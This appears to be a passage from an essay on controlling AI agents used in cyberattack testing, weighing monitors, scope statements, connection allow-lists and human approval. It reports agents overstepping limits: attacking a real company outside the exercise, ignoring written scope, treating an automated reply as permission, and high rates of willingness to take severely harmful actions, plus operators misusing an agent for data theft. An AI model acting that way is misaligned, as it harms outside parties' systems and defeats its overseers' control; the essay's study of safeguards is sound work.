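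A monitor that stopped every attempt to take over a computer would have ended these runs early, even though AISI owned the network and wanted the attack to happen. Authorised tests can also include evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores evasion as a skill and finds Astra hardly better at it than Sol. Commercial users of AI-driven red-team frameworks have similar needs.

This is a strong objection to banning particular actions outright. Whether an agent may take an action has to depend on scope and consent, as it does for human testers. Scope is easier to check with an agent than in a conversation, because the agent has to connect to a particular system, which the developer can compare with an approved list.

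Stating the scope helps keep an agent within it. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Astra's behaviour in AISI's tests shows that written limits are not enough. Blocking connections to anything outside the scope is safer, because a badly behaved agent then can't reach other people's systems. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

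Newer models may also need such barriers. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still far too high for an agent with internet access.

Blocking connections to systems outside an approved list protects strangers from an honest tester's agent, but a dishonest operator can put the victims on the list. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be testers, and they could also have claimed that their targets were clients. For tests on other people's systems, the developer therefore needs evidence from the owner, or at least a verified tester with a reputation to lose.

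Requiring a person to approve each serious step isn't enough either. Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission, which a human reviewer could prevent. But in the GTG-1002 case, the attackers were the reviewers, and they approved the exploitation and the theft of data.
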